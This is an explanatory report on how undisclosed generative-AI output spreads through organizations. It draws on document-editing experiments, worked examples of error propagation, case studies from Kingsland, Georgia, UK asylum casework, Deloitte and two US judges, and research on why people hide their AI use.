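Firms in the Italian study were already using AI to search their own archives, including policies, support tickets and records of lessons learned. One manager reported that "we added 'source-of-truth' tags to prevent synthetic text from becoming canon." The tags should help with text that everyone knows is AI-generated, such as an automatic summary of a dashboard. They would not help with the bridge report, because it is a signed engineering document and a clerk would probably tag it as a source of truth.

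*Generative AI and Organisational Collective Intelligence* sets out a theory of how this could weaken an organization. It divides an organization's thinking into five layers, from bottom to top: gathering information, interpretation, reasoning, action and memory. Each layer depends on the ones below it, so a weakness in gathering information affects decisions too. What the organization remembers then affects what it looks for next time. The paper illustrates the theory with an imaginary financial advisory firm.

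Matthias Holweg and Thomas Davenport describe "knowledge decay," in which errors in polished AI work accumulate over months until employees stop trusting their own firm's documents, according to The Next Web's *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (2026). No controlled study has tested this. The nearest figures come from a 2025 survey of 1,150 US workers, 41% of whom said that in the past month they had received "workslop," meaning AI-generated work that looks good but lacks substance. The survey counts only cases that recipients recognized, so it would miss AI output that they took for ordinary competent work.

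### What repeated AI editing does to a document

People also increasingly use models to edit documents in circulation. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested how this affects the contents by giving 19 language models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and program code. The researchers asked for a substantial edit and then for its reverse. For example, a model might split a ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one. Perfect editing would restore the original, so any difference is damage. The researchers chained ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, with no human checking in between.

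The three strongest models lost 19%, 27% and 29% of the content on average. About 80% of the damage came from a few round trips that each lost at least 10 points, and the other rounds went almost perfectly. This makes spot checks less reliable, since a model can handle several edits well and then ruin the next one. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest more often left an item in place but got it wrong, which a reader is less likely to notice than a gap.

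Twenty unchecked edits is a lot for a council report. After a single round trip, the same three models had lost only 3% to 6% of the content, although between one run in 15 and one in seven already had a large failure. The results are also for models available in spring 2026. Newer models have probably improved on these figures, since OpenAI's models went from preserving 14.7% of the content to 71.5% in 16 months.

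The study's findings changed slightly when the trade press reported them. Laban and colleagues tested four models with tools and found that they did worse than without them, by an average of 6 points, though the researchers add that their tool setup was basic and that a better one might help. Barry's trade-press article, *AI Plays Telephone With Your Workplace Documents*, reports near the top that tools "made no measurable difference" and mentions the drop further down. A software executive in the article concludes that more capability won't fix the problem, although more capable models did far better in the tests.

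A garbled figure is harder to correct when its source has been lost. If the final report gives 48 weeks and the budget annex gives 84, someone with access to the analyst's draft can check which is right in a minute. Barry quotes a managing partner at the research firm Gartner as saying that most companies have "no verification framework worth the name." That is one person's impression, and several of the other people Barry quotes work for companies that sell document software.

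### Illustration: an AI estimate that passes through two people

Passing through several hands can weaken the AI's influence as well as hide it. Suppose the analyst gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5, and her department head then gives her report a weight of 0.4. Both are realistic values, going by the advice experiments. Each of them has a first estimate of their own, so:

analyst's report = 0.5 × analyst's first estimate + 0.5 × AI's estimate

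final estimate = 0.6 × department head's first estimate + 0.4 × analyst's report

Putting the analyst's report into the second formula gives:

final estimate = 0.6 × department head's first estimate + 0.2 × analyst's first estimate + 0.2 × AI's estimate

The AI's share of the final figure is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. If the department head initially estimates 45 weeks, the analyst 40 and the AI 60, the analyst reports 50 and the final estimate is 47. Raising the AI's answer by 20 weeks, to 80, would raise the final estimate by four weeks, to 51.

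This calculation assumes that the weights stay the same however far apart the figures are. It also assumes that the department head had a figure in mind before he read the report, and that he didn't get it from the same AI. If he has no figure of his own and signs what he is given, the AI's share stays at 0.5. If he reached his first estimate by giving the same AI answer a weight of 0.5, the AI's share is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2, which is also 0.5. Most councillors have no first estimate of a bridge closure, so the last steps in the chain probably dilute the AI's share very little.

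Prose doesn't dilute in this way either. A paragraph that three people read and leave alone reaches the council whole.

### Illustration: four analysts who use the same AI

Suppose a manager wants a more reliable figure, so she asks four analysts for separate estimates and takes a plain average of their reports. She doesn't know that all four consulted the same AI, received the same estimate and gave it a weight of 0.5. Assume that the analysts' first estimates and the AI's estimate are right on average, and that all five errors are independent, each with a variance of 100 (a typical error of about 10 weeks).

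The error in each report is half the analyst's own error plus half the AI's. Halving an error divides its variance by four, and the variances of independent errors add up:

variance of one report = 100/4 + 100/4 = 50

When the manager averages the reports, the analysts' own errors partly cancel. The average of four independent errors with variance 100 has a variance of 100/4, or 25. The AI's error is identical in every report, so it doesn't cancel at all. Each part still enters at half strength:

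variance of the average = 25/4 + 100/4 = 6.25 + 25 = 31.25

A manager who knows how accurate a single report is, but thinks the four are independent, divides the variance of 50 by four and expects 12.5. That implies a typical error of about 3.5 weeks, but the actual figure is about 5.6 weeks.

The AI made each report more accurate, cutting its variance from 100 to 50. But it made the four analysts' combined estimate worse, because the average of their reports would have had a variance of 25 without it. On these assumptions, the AI improves the average of two reports, makes no difference to the average of three, and worsens the average of four or more.

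The manager would see no sign of the AI's error in the reports themselves. The error pushes all of them in the same direction, so they agree with each other more than unaided estimates would. If she judged their reliability by how much they differ, she would see a variance of about 25 among them and expect their average to have a variance of only 6.25.

If the analysts had written down their first estimates and the AI's answer, she would have five independent figures, and their plain average would have a variance of 100/5, or 20. In this example, the variance is 31.25 instead of 20 only because the information about sources is missing.

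Real cases will usually be less clear-cut. Analysts in one department share training and data, so their errors wouldn't be fully independent even without the AI, and using it would reduce their independence by less. If the AI's errors had a variance below 75 instead of 100, the four AI-assisted reports would be more accurate than four unaided ones, but the manager would still be too confident in them.

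### Whether review removes more errors than it hides

Organizations have review stages because reviewers catch mistakes. The department head may remember the nesting birds that stopped work on the last bridge. The chief engineer may know that no repair of this type has ever taken 60 weeks. Even without such knowledge, a reader with an independent view reduces the AI's error, as the chain calculation shows. The workslop survey can also be read as good news, because a large number of workers noticed poor AI output from colleagues. They said each case took them nearly two hours to deal with, which suggests that many of them did something about it.

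Firms can also design reviews with AI in mind. Some managers who wrote to Cristofaro et al. had colleagues check AI output together, recorded disagreement along with the outcome, or compared important summaries with the original records by hand.

Greenberg's study is a reason not to expect too much of review. Most of the journal articles he examined had been through peer review, and the grant proposals had been through expert panels, yet they still contained distorted citations. But he could only study what reviewers had let through. All the proposals had won funding, and the authorities released nine of the 27 he requested. Reviewers may have stopped many worse claims that left no trace in the literature.

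No published study seems to have followed AI output through an organization's documents and measured how much of it lost its source, or whether the final decisions were worse for it. Cristofaro and colleagues studied an organizational setting but did not measure the documents. The measurements by Laban and colleagues were made outside an organization.

A large employer could fill the gap by keeping every version of a few hundred documents, from the first prompt to the signature, and having people record their own estimates before consulting a model. Researchers could then plant known errors in some of the AI output, vary the number of reviewers, and randomly assign whether a note on the AI's role stayed with the document or was removed after the first draft. The planted errors would be corrected before anyone acted on the output.

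The test should count how many planted errors survive each stage, and how many new errors and missing caveats each stage adds. If the total falls steadily even when reviewers know nothing about the AI, review is working and losing the source does little harm. If it falls only when the note stays attached, reviewers need to know the source to review well. If it stays level or rises, extra signatures are making the report look more authoritative without making it more accurate. Forecasts would also need to be compared with what eventually happened, across many reports at once, because an error that all the reports share can't be seen in any one of them.

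## Four official documents whose AI use came to light later

Outsiders have occasionally worked out later how AI output got into an official document. In each of these four cases, someone affected by the document or responsible for it didn't know about the AI: the city council in Kingsland, Georgia; asylum claimants in Britain; the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, which had paid for a report; and a US federal judge, who issued the opinion. Someone clearly used AI in all four cases, but it is much harder to show that the AI changed a decision.

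### Kingsland's data center ordinance

Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), an investigation by the reporter Steven Hsieh, traces a data center ordinance in Kingsland, Georgia, from ChatGPT to the city council. The city of about 20,000 people had no building standards for data centers when its city manager, Lee Spell, began hearing talk of one. On December 23, 2025, he gave ChatGPT some rules that officials in DeKalb County, Georgia, had proposed, with the instruction "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia." ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute. The following March, one council member praised the work and said, "I don't know who put it together," just before the council passed the ordinance 3–0.

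Hsieh could trace ChatGPT's role in the ordinance because Spell released his entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions from November 2023 to September 2026, in response to a public records request. The logs show that the chatbot wrote and edited most of the ordinance, including the preamble and the standards for water and noise. But it worked from DeKalb's text, so part of the substance presumably came from officials there. Small cities often borrow each other's ordinances, and a human drafter might have started from the same document.

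*ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (AI Governance Institute, 2026), which summarizes Hsieh's findings, reports that nobody told the council about the AI before its votes and that the city had no policy on using it. The member's remark fits that account, although it shows only what one person didn't know.

The ordinance soon ran into trouble for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman asked the city to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centers. In April Spell met Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, a local environmental group, and learned that the city had skipped a public hearing, which Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Raw Story's *Reword this without sound like we broke the law* (2026) takes its title from what he typed into ChatGPT later that day while working on a follow-up email to her.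 Spell maintains that a hearing may not have been necessary.

In May the city proposed suspending the ordinance for 90 days, and Spell apologized in a public notice for an "unintentional procedural oversight." News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) describes the notice and the ordinance in some detail without mentioning AI. By then the businessman had withdrawn his request after objections, including one from the commander of a nearby submarine base that The Current's *Camden set to vote on data center moratorium amid Kingsland rezone vote* (2026) calls an unusual plea. Downing's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* (2026) reports that the council later rescinded the ordinance. Hsieh's investigation came out in late November, more than six months after the apology, and people had been able to challenge the ordinance without knowing who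 or what had written it.

It is unclear whether ChatGPT affected the outcome. The ordinance restricted large data centers to light and "heavy industrial" zones, an embarrassing mistake because Kingsland has no heavy industrial district. But the phrase may have come from DeKalb's draft, and somebody copying it by hand could have missed the problem too. The missing hearing was the city's failure, not ChatGPT's. Still, Spell often does work that would otherwise go to an in-house lawyer, and a lawyer drafting a zoning ordinance might well have asked when the hearing was. If so, the AI mattered because it replaced someone who would have raised the problem, but the logs don't show whether that happened.

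A less prominent ordinance gives better evidence. It dealt with backflow, the flow of used or contaminated water back into the public supply. ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution setting fees, then to write a guide for staff, and Spell replied "yes" each time. Two weeks later the city approved the package almost unchanged. It contained a $25 annual registration fee, which the city's water superintendent told Hsieh should have been a one-time charge. According to Downing, the superintendent didn't recognize another of the fees.

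This case has an AI draft, a nearly identical final document, and an official with relevant knowledge who disagrees with what the final document requires. Together, they come close to showing that AI changed an outcome. But there is no proof that the city would have set the fee correctly without ChatGPT, and it isn't clear whether anyone paid the extra money.

Spell responded to the wider criticism by saying that every ordinance receives human review, and that the city uses ChatGPT's text as written when it needs no editing. The logs don't contradict this outright. One policy, on discrimination in federally funded programmes, came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed. The lack of other edits doesn't show whether anyone reviewed it, because a careful reviewer who found nothing wrong would also have made none. The backflow fee suggests that the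 review could miss things, at least when the person checking wasn't the one who knew the subject.

Spell doesn't seem to have tried hard to hide his AI use, given that he released the logs. But Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, hid ChatGPT's role in 2023 when he presented its unedited proposal about stolen water meters to his 35 colleagues, who passed it unanimously. He later told the Associated Press that if he had revealed its origin, it "certainly wouldn't even have been taken to a vote," the Jamaica Gleaner (2023) reported. If he was right, the concealment changed the outcome, whatever the quality of the text.

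### AI summaries in UK asylum cases

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for immigration, gives its asylum caseworkers two tools built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o. One summarizes the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other is a search tool that answers questions about the government's information on particular countries. All caseworkers have had the search tool since July 2025 and the summaries since April 2026. A claimant is usually in no position to ask how a caseworker prepared, whereas a council member in Kingsland could have asked who wrote the ordinance.

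*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026 by the digital rights campaign Open Rights Group, reports that claimants are still not told when AI summarizes their case. The tools were already public knowledge, since the Home Office had published an evaluation of them 18 months earlier, but a claimant can't see the summary of her own interview. If it leaves out an arrest or confuses two dates, she can't correct it, and the refusal letter may not show where the misunderstanding began.

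The group used six freedom of information responses, two letters from ministers and the answers to eleven written parliamentary questions from the MPs Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer to piece together how the Home Office was using the tools. It found that Home Office experts had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

That number matters because the Home Office had tested the tool with checks that largely disappeared in general use. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots in which specialists reviewed every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The evaluation found no sign that the tool had made decisions better or worse, but this result applies to summaries that had already passed the specialists' review.

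If the live tool produces 10,000 summaries and 9% are flawed, as in the pilot, 900 will be flawed. Experts who check a random 0.3% will look at 30 summaries and should expect to find about three of the flawed ones, leaving nearly 900 for caseworkers to catch. The real error rate could differ from the pilot's. Open Rights Group says the live checks found a higher rate, but a 0.3% sample can't measure it precisely unless the total number of summaries is very large.

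In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) gave the department's main defence. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and they can't use the tool to decide it for them. Regular quality checks on decisions also cover whether the caseworker considered every document. The Home Office logs every question put to the search tool, but the claimant doesn't hold that log. Norris cited the logging, along with testing and training, when an MP asked whether claimants would be informed.

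The defence is reasonable up to a point, because a caseworker who reads the full transcript should notice if the summary has left out an arrest. In the pilot, however, people with the summaries got through the transcripts 23 minutes faster, a saving of 32%. They may have read everything but known what to look for. The evaluation describes the summary as a refresher that helped people find their way back into a case. Or some of them may have read less. Either way, the summary could have influenced the decision, by directing their attention if they read everything or by replacing some of the evidence if they read less.

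None of the 11 caseworkers interviewed after the summary pilot felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions or could do so. This is weak evidence that the summaries had no influence, since many people in the autocomplete experiments denied an influence that was visible in their group's answers. The caseworkers' view is also in slight tension with a later answer from Norris, who said that AI provides information that "can further inform choices." The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple, which made each claim slower to check.

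Both sides sometimes make the pilot sound more conclusive than it was. Campaigners cite the 23% of caseworkers who weren't fully confident in the summaries, which is about six of the 26 people who answered that survey. The Home Office's finding on decision quality has a similar weakness. Its reviewers checked an unspecified sample from 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Even if they had checked every case and about 80% had passed, the margin of error on the difference would have been around 9 percentage points. Nobody attributed a failed decision to the tool, which counts in its favour, but reviewers could only have spotted such a failure by comparing the decision with both the summary and the transcript.

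The Home Office refused a request from Foxglove, another campaign group, to release the tool's equality assessment, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*. Open Rights Group reports that the department also confirmed it hadn't followed the government's AI Playbook, and cited the pilots as the explanation. The pilots ended in December 2024, before the Playbook was published in February 2025, so they couldn't have followed it, but the timing doesn't excuse the rollout.

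No published evidence shows that a summary changed the result of a particular claim. Some might emerge from legal challenges. Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion, and its authors think applicants could use their findings to challenge decisions, according to EIN, an immigration law information service. Useful evidence in such a challenge would be a mistake that appears in both the summary and the refusal letter but not in the transcript. Even that would not be conclusive, since the caseworker might have refused the claim on other grounds.

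### Deloitte's health workforce plan

Unlike the Home Office, the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, seems not to have known that AI was used in its document. It paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to deal with its shortage of nurses, doctors and other health workers. The 526-page plan appeared in May 2025. That November The Independent, a news site in the province, reported that at least four of the plan's citations referred to research that didn't exist or that nobody could find.

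Some of the supposed authors were real. The plan credited Martha MacLeod, a retired nursing professor in British Columbia, with a study of the cost-effectiveness of recruiting rural nurses. She told The Independent that her team had never done such an analysis and lacked the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher in Nova Scotia, said a paper listed under her name did not exist.

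Deloitte replied that it stood by its recommendations and would correct the citations. It said AI had not written the plan but had been "selectively used to support a small number of research citations." The plan the province had bought did not include this explanation, which Deloitte gave in response to reporters six months after the plan came out.

The statement does not make clear what the AI did. A consultant may have written a sentence about recruitment incentives from experience, then asked a chatbot for a reference. In that case the AI did not shape the claim, but the claim lacked the evidence that the footnote implied. Or the consultant may have asked the chatbot what research says about incentives and built the passage on its answer, in which case the AI supplied part of the argument. Both can produce the same false footnote, and telling them apart would require drafts or chat logs.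 Deloitte's wording suggests the first, but the firm has an obvious interest in that explanation.

The recommendations may have stayed in the plan after the false studies were removed because they rested on other, sound evidence, which is quite possible in a plan of more than 500 pages, or because nobody reconsidered them. To find out, somebody would have to check which recommendation each passage with a false citation supports and whether the remaining evidence is enough. The province's actual decisions on hiring and pay would still depend on budgets and negotiations as well as the plan.

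A few weeks earlier, Deloitte's Australian firm had agreed to repay the final instalment on a A$440,000 report for a government department after Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, found references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed the use of GPT-4o. Here too, the recommendations stayed the same.

### The court orders of Judges Neals and Wingate

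In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious mistakes. In October, both explained in letters to Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, that someone on their staff had used AI. Citation errors are harder to dismiss as footnote problems in a ruling than in a consulting firm's report, because earlier cases are part of the reason for a court's decision.

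Judge Julien Neals, in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. About three weeks later, a lawyer for the company wrote to point out quotations that did not appear in the cases the opinion cited. The opinion also misreported three dismissed cases as ones the courts had refused to dismiss. Neals withdrew the ruling the day after the lawyer's letter. In his letter to Grassley, he wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research "without authorization, without disclosure," and against the rules of both his chambers and the law school. Neals had given his staff the chambers rule orally and has since put it in writing.

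By then, lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit in New Jersey had already submitted the opinion to support their side, treating it like any other federal judge's opinion.

In Mississippi, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public education. His order named parties who weren't in the case and misquoted the law. After the state's lawyers raised the problems, he replaced the order and initially blamed clerical error. In his letter to Grassley, he explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to bring together information from the court file, and that the court had issued an early draft before the usual reviews. He now requires a second clerk to review drafts and has staff attach printed copies of the cases they cite.

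Only Neals clearly describes AI use that a staff member kept from him. Wingate's account is mainly about a missed review, which could have happened even if he had known that his clerk used Perplexity. A written ban addresses the problem of Neals's intern using AI without permission, but it wouldn't have stopped Wingate's Mississippi chambers from issuing the wrong draft, though a second reader might have caught it.

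In Mississippi, the replacement order still blocked the law, and in August, after further argument, Wingate blocked parts of it for longer. This suggests that the faulty draft didn't determine the outcome, but it doesn't prove it, because the same judge made all three rulings and had already publicly committed himself to the first.

The New Jersey errors are more worrying on this point. All three misreported outcomes made it look more normal for a court to let such a lawsuit continue, as Neals then did. The cases were real, so a reader who checked only whether they existed would have missed the errors. But judges can refuse to dismiss a case for several independent reasons, and the letter doesn't show which way Neals was leaning before he saw the research. As with the bridge analyst's first estimate, that information was never in the file.

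### Which cases become known

Lawyers found the errors in the CorMedix opinion in about three weeks. The problems with the Newfoundland citations took six months to come out, and Kingsland's use of ChatGPT came out more than eight months after the council's vote. One likely reason for the difference is that CorMedix was paying lawyers to look for weaknesses in a ruling against it. Few people have a similar incentive to check the references in a health workforce plan, and an ordinance has no references.

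Known cases therefore aren't a fair sample of hidden AI use. Suppose that governments receive 1,000 reports written with undisclosed AI help, and that 100 of them contain a false citation. Outsiders discover the AI use in 30 of those 100 and in nine of the other 900, perhaps because someone released a log. The public then knows of 39 cases, and 30 of them (77%) contain a false citation, compared with 10% of all 1,000 reports. Anyone judging from the known cases would greatly overestimate how often AI invents sources and would be unaware of the other 961 reports.

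Leftover chatbot text can also expose AI use. Wilkins (2026) reports in *City Manager Prompts ChatGPT* that Florida congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna's use of the chatbot Claude on a defence bill came to light after its advice was accidentally pasted into the public record. Officials leave no such clue if they delete the stray text or take only an idea or a figure from the chatbot. Detection software would also miss a borrowed idea or figure.

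The undiscovered cases may be no worse than the known ones. Many must be harmless, such as a correct summary that saved somebody an hour. Others may involve a slant that nobody would recognize as a mistake. The Kingsland ordinance required data centers to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, but let the city manager waive the requirement. News4JAX listed the requirement among the ordinance's main provisions but didn't mention the waiver. The waiver may be sensible, and it could have come from Spell, DeKalb's officials or ChatGPT. It doesn't look like an AI error, so without the logs nobody would have a reason to ask where it came from.

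Summaries in asylum cases have the same problem. An invented conviction is likely to attract attention. But a summary could do as much damage without a false statement if it reports a claimant's two inconsistent dates and leaves out her explanation for them. A reviewer would have to read the whole transcript to find the omission.

Better sampling would mean listing officials or documents and requesting their AI records whether or not anything had gone wrong. Hsieh's investigation began roughly this way, with more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments. But some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching when he published, and a handful sent screenshots of only a few sessions. Spell, unusually, sent everything. A city manager willing to do that may use AI more openly than others, or worry less about it, so the Kingsland records can't establish how common the city's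 practices are.

Reporters in Washington State requested two years of ChatGPT logs from nearly a dozen cities. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) concentrates on Bellingham and Everett because those cities responded fastest and most fully. Most of the logs showed staff doing routine work, such as debugging code, formatting spreadsheets and softening the tone of emails. This suggests that the more dramatic cases are not typical, although a request for ChatGPT logs would miss work that staff did with another chatbot or on an account the city didn't know about.

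## Why people do not say that they used AI

Ramiro Rosário, the councillor in Porto Alegre, said he kept quiet about ChatGPT because his colleagues would never have voted on its proposal if they had known. He may well have been right to worry, since people who admit to using AI tend to be trusted a little less. Others say nothing because a rule forbids what they did, or because they think the help was too slight to mention.

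### How often people disclose AI use

Academic journals provide the best figures because many of them have written rules on AI use. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had AI policies, and nearly all of those policies required authors to disclose AI use. But of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76, or about one in 1,000, disclosed AI help with the writing. He and Bu estimated actual use with a statistical method that works on large groups of papers but can't identify which ones used AI. Their estimate of AI content for early 2025 was about 40 times the disclosure rate.

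The true gap is uncertain. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgements. Many journals ask authors to put them in a separate section before the references, and a few collect them through the submission system. The ratio also compares an estimated share of AI content with a share of papers, which are not quite the same thing.

Asking every author directly produces more disclosures, but still not many. Thirteen medical journals in the JAMA Network have required authors to answer a question about AI use since 2023. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues report that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The share rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) applied a detector to one of the journals and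 flagged 11.2% of its publications as of March 2025, few of which acknowledged AI use. The detector flagged only 40% of the papers that did acknowledge it, so it probably also missed a lot of light use in other papers.

*Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to ten cancer research journals in 2024. The detector flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false alarms can't explain much of the 23%. Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although the publisher required them to (Price 2025, *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews*).

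Computer scientists are much more forthcoming about AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found AI disclosure statements in 40% of the papers accepted at one leading conference and 64% of those submitted to another. They did not measure AI use, and some of the statements they counted say that no AI was used. Still, the figures show that widespread disclosure is possible.

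Newspapers rarely disclose AI use. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) examined 200 articles, each from a different newspaper, that the detector Pangram had flagged for AI use. Only seven mentioned AI. Some of the researchers work for Pangram's maker, but the detector's error rate in an independent test suggests that only about two of the 200 were false positives. Most of the writers broke no published rule, because 186 of the newspapers had no public AI policy. Some reporters may not know that they have anything to disclose. One article that Pangram classed as human-written contained an apparently AI-generated quotation, which the reporter had probably received from the person quoted.

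In a survey by the software company Atlassian, 94% of US knowledge workers said they used AI, and about three in four said they were open about it with their manager and peers (Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*). The share who aren't open about it is probably higher than the remaining quarter, because someone who hides AI use from a manager may also hide it from a survey.

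### What people lose by disclosing

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one, people who disclosed AI use were trusted less. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports three of the results: students' trust fell by 16% when a professor used AI for grading, investors' trust fell by 18% when a firm's advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust fell by 20% when a graphic designer disclosed it.

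Trust still fell when people softened the disclosure by saying that AI had only proofread the text, or that a human had reviewed its output. It fell more when someone else exposed the AI use, for instance with a detector, than after any of the disclosures. A positive view of technology reduced the loss only slightly, according to the researchers' own account, the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025).

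In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working for a warehouse company and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Average trust in the director was 2.38 among people who saw that he had drafted the letter with ChatGPT, and 2.81 among those who saw no mention of AI. That is a 15% drop, but with so few participants, the true drop could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice as large.

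People who knew the director had used ChatGPT also saw his way of working as less typical and him as less committed and authentic. Schilke and Reimann propose that people first notice the unusual practice, which then makes them question the person's effort and sincerity. The experiment can't confirm that order because it measured all three impressions without varying them separately.

Colleagues judge AI users harshly too. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports this finding from four experiments with 4,439 people. In one, described in *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025), 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other two groups, so they weren't simply objecting to people getting help.

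In another experiment, Reif and colleagues asked 497 people to imagine doing a work task with either generative AI or an ordinary software dashboard. Those who imagined using AI expected managers and coworkers to see them as lazier and easier to replace, and said they would be less likely to tell anyone what they had used.

AI users can lose credit even when their work is just as good. In *The hidden penalty of using AI at work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had 1,026 engineers review identical code. Reviewers who thought the programmer had used AI rated that person's competence 9% lower, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. In Atlassian's experiment with nearly 1,000 knowledge workers, people were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a peer for a high-visibility project if the peer had disclosed AI use, although the output was the same.

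Clients face a similar penalty when they check a professional's advice with AI. Gerri Spassova and Mauricio Palmeira tested this in four experiments with roughly 180 to 300 people each (Setionago 2026, *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships*). Participants imagined they had advised a client who then got a second opinion. They were less motivated to keep working with a client who had asked an AI than with one who had asked another human adviser, and they saw the AI user as less competent and less warm. This held even when the client had used AI only for background information.

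Spassova and Palmeira think professionals are insulted when a client treats software as their equal. Only one of the four experiments used people with real experience as advisers, and all four used imagined clients, so the effect may be weaker in a long relationship. Spassova still says it is currently "better for clients not to disclose to their advisors that they consulted AI" (Monash University, *Revealed: the hidden harms of seeking an AI second opinion*). A lawyer whose client follows that advice may answer a chatbot's objections without knowing that they came from one.

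### When silence pays

Someone deciding whether to disclose AI use has to compare a fairly certain loss of trust now with a possible larger loss later. If trust is all that matters to them, silence pays when:

trust lost by disclosing > chance of exposure × trust lost on exposure

Suppose the bridge analyst's department head trusts her at 80 on a scale of 100, and disclosing that she used a model would lower that trust by 16 points, the same 20% drop as for the graphic designers. Suppose also that if she kept quiet, she would have a 5% chance of being exposed, which would lower it by 40 points. The expected loss from silence is 0.05 × 40, or 2 points, compared with 16 for disclosure. She would do better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure was above 16/40, or 40%.

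The answer can change if she uses AI regularly. Over 20 reports, each with an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that her AI use is discovered at least once is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the expected loss is about 26 points. If she would lose trust only once, whether she disclosed her AI use or someone discovered it, she should tell her department head at the start. But she may never notice this if she decides one report at a time.

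The 20% is the only figure in this example that comes from an experiment. The real chance of exposure is unknown and must vary a lot, but it seems low for ordinary text. Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI* reports that readers of personal messages usually don't suspect AI unless it is obvious, so people who use it secretly run almost no risk. Regular audits or requests for chat logs would make exposure more likely, and a fine or dismissal would make its consequences worse. Schilke and Reimann argue that a disclosure rule needs strong enforcement because otherwise only the people who obey it lose trust.

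The inequality also covers only the effects on the person deciding whether to disclose AI use. If the analyst doesn't say she used AI, the council loses a reason to ask for a second estimate, but that loss doesn't affect her calculation.

Organizations, like individuals, can have an incentive not to disclose AI use. UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, describes a memo in which Business Insider's editor-in-chief allowed journalists to draft stories with AI, possibly without telling readers. In a survey Darden cites, 94% of news readers wanted to know when reporters use AI. A newsroom that tells them may still lose their trust.

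### Whether the penalty will last and whether it is fair

The penalty may shrink as AI use becomes normal. Reif and colleagues had 1,718 people act as hiring managers and choose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. Their pay depended on how well the chosen candidate performed. Managers who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't, while managers who used it frequently tended to prefer those who did. This fits Schilke and Reimann's theory, because a practice that no longer seems unusual shouldn't raise doubts about effort. *Inspired or entitled?* similarly argues that coworkers learn less from knowing who uses AI once everyone does.

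Other results make it less likely that the penalty will disappear quickly. Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among people who often used AI, and Atlassian found a penalty among knowledge workers, nearly all of whom now use AI. The hiring experiment may differ because its managers were paid to find the best performer, and those who used AI knew it could help. None of these studies repeated an experiment over several years, which would be the best way to tell whether the penalty is fading.

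Disclosure may even increase trust when readers already suspect AI. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a 2026 study of research abstracts in which readers who saw no disclosure speculated about where the text came from. A disclosure ended the speculation and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. In that situation the left side of the inequality is negative, so disclosing is the better choice even with no risk of exposure.

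Some of the distrust may be deserved. Russell and colleagues found made-up or incorrect claims in 41 of 100 newspaper articles that the detector classed as AI-generated, and in 5 of 100 that it classed as human-written. Gartenberg and colleagues found that submissions to *Organization Science* had become harder to read since ChatGPT's release, and that heavily AI-generated papers accounted for nearly all of the change. A reader who can't check every claim has a reason to be more careful with such texts.

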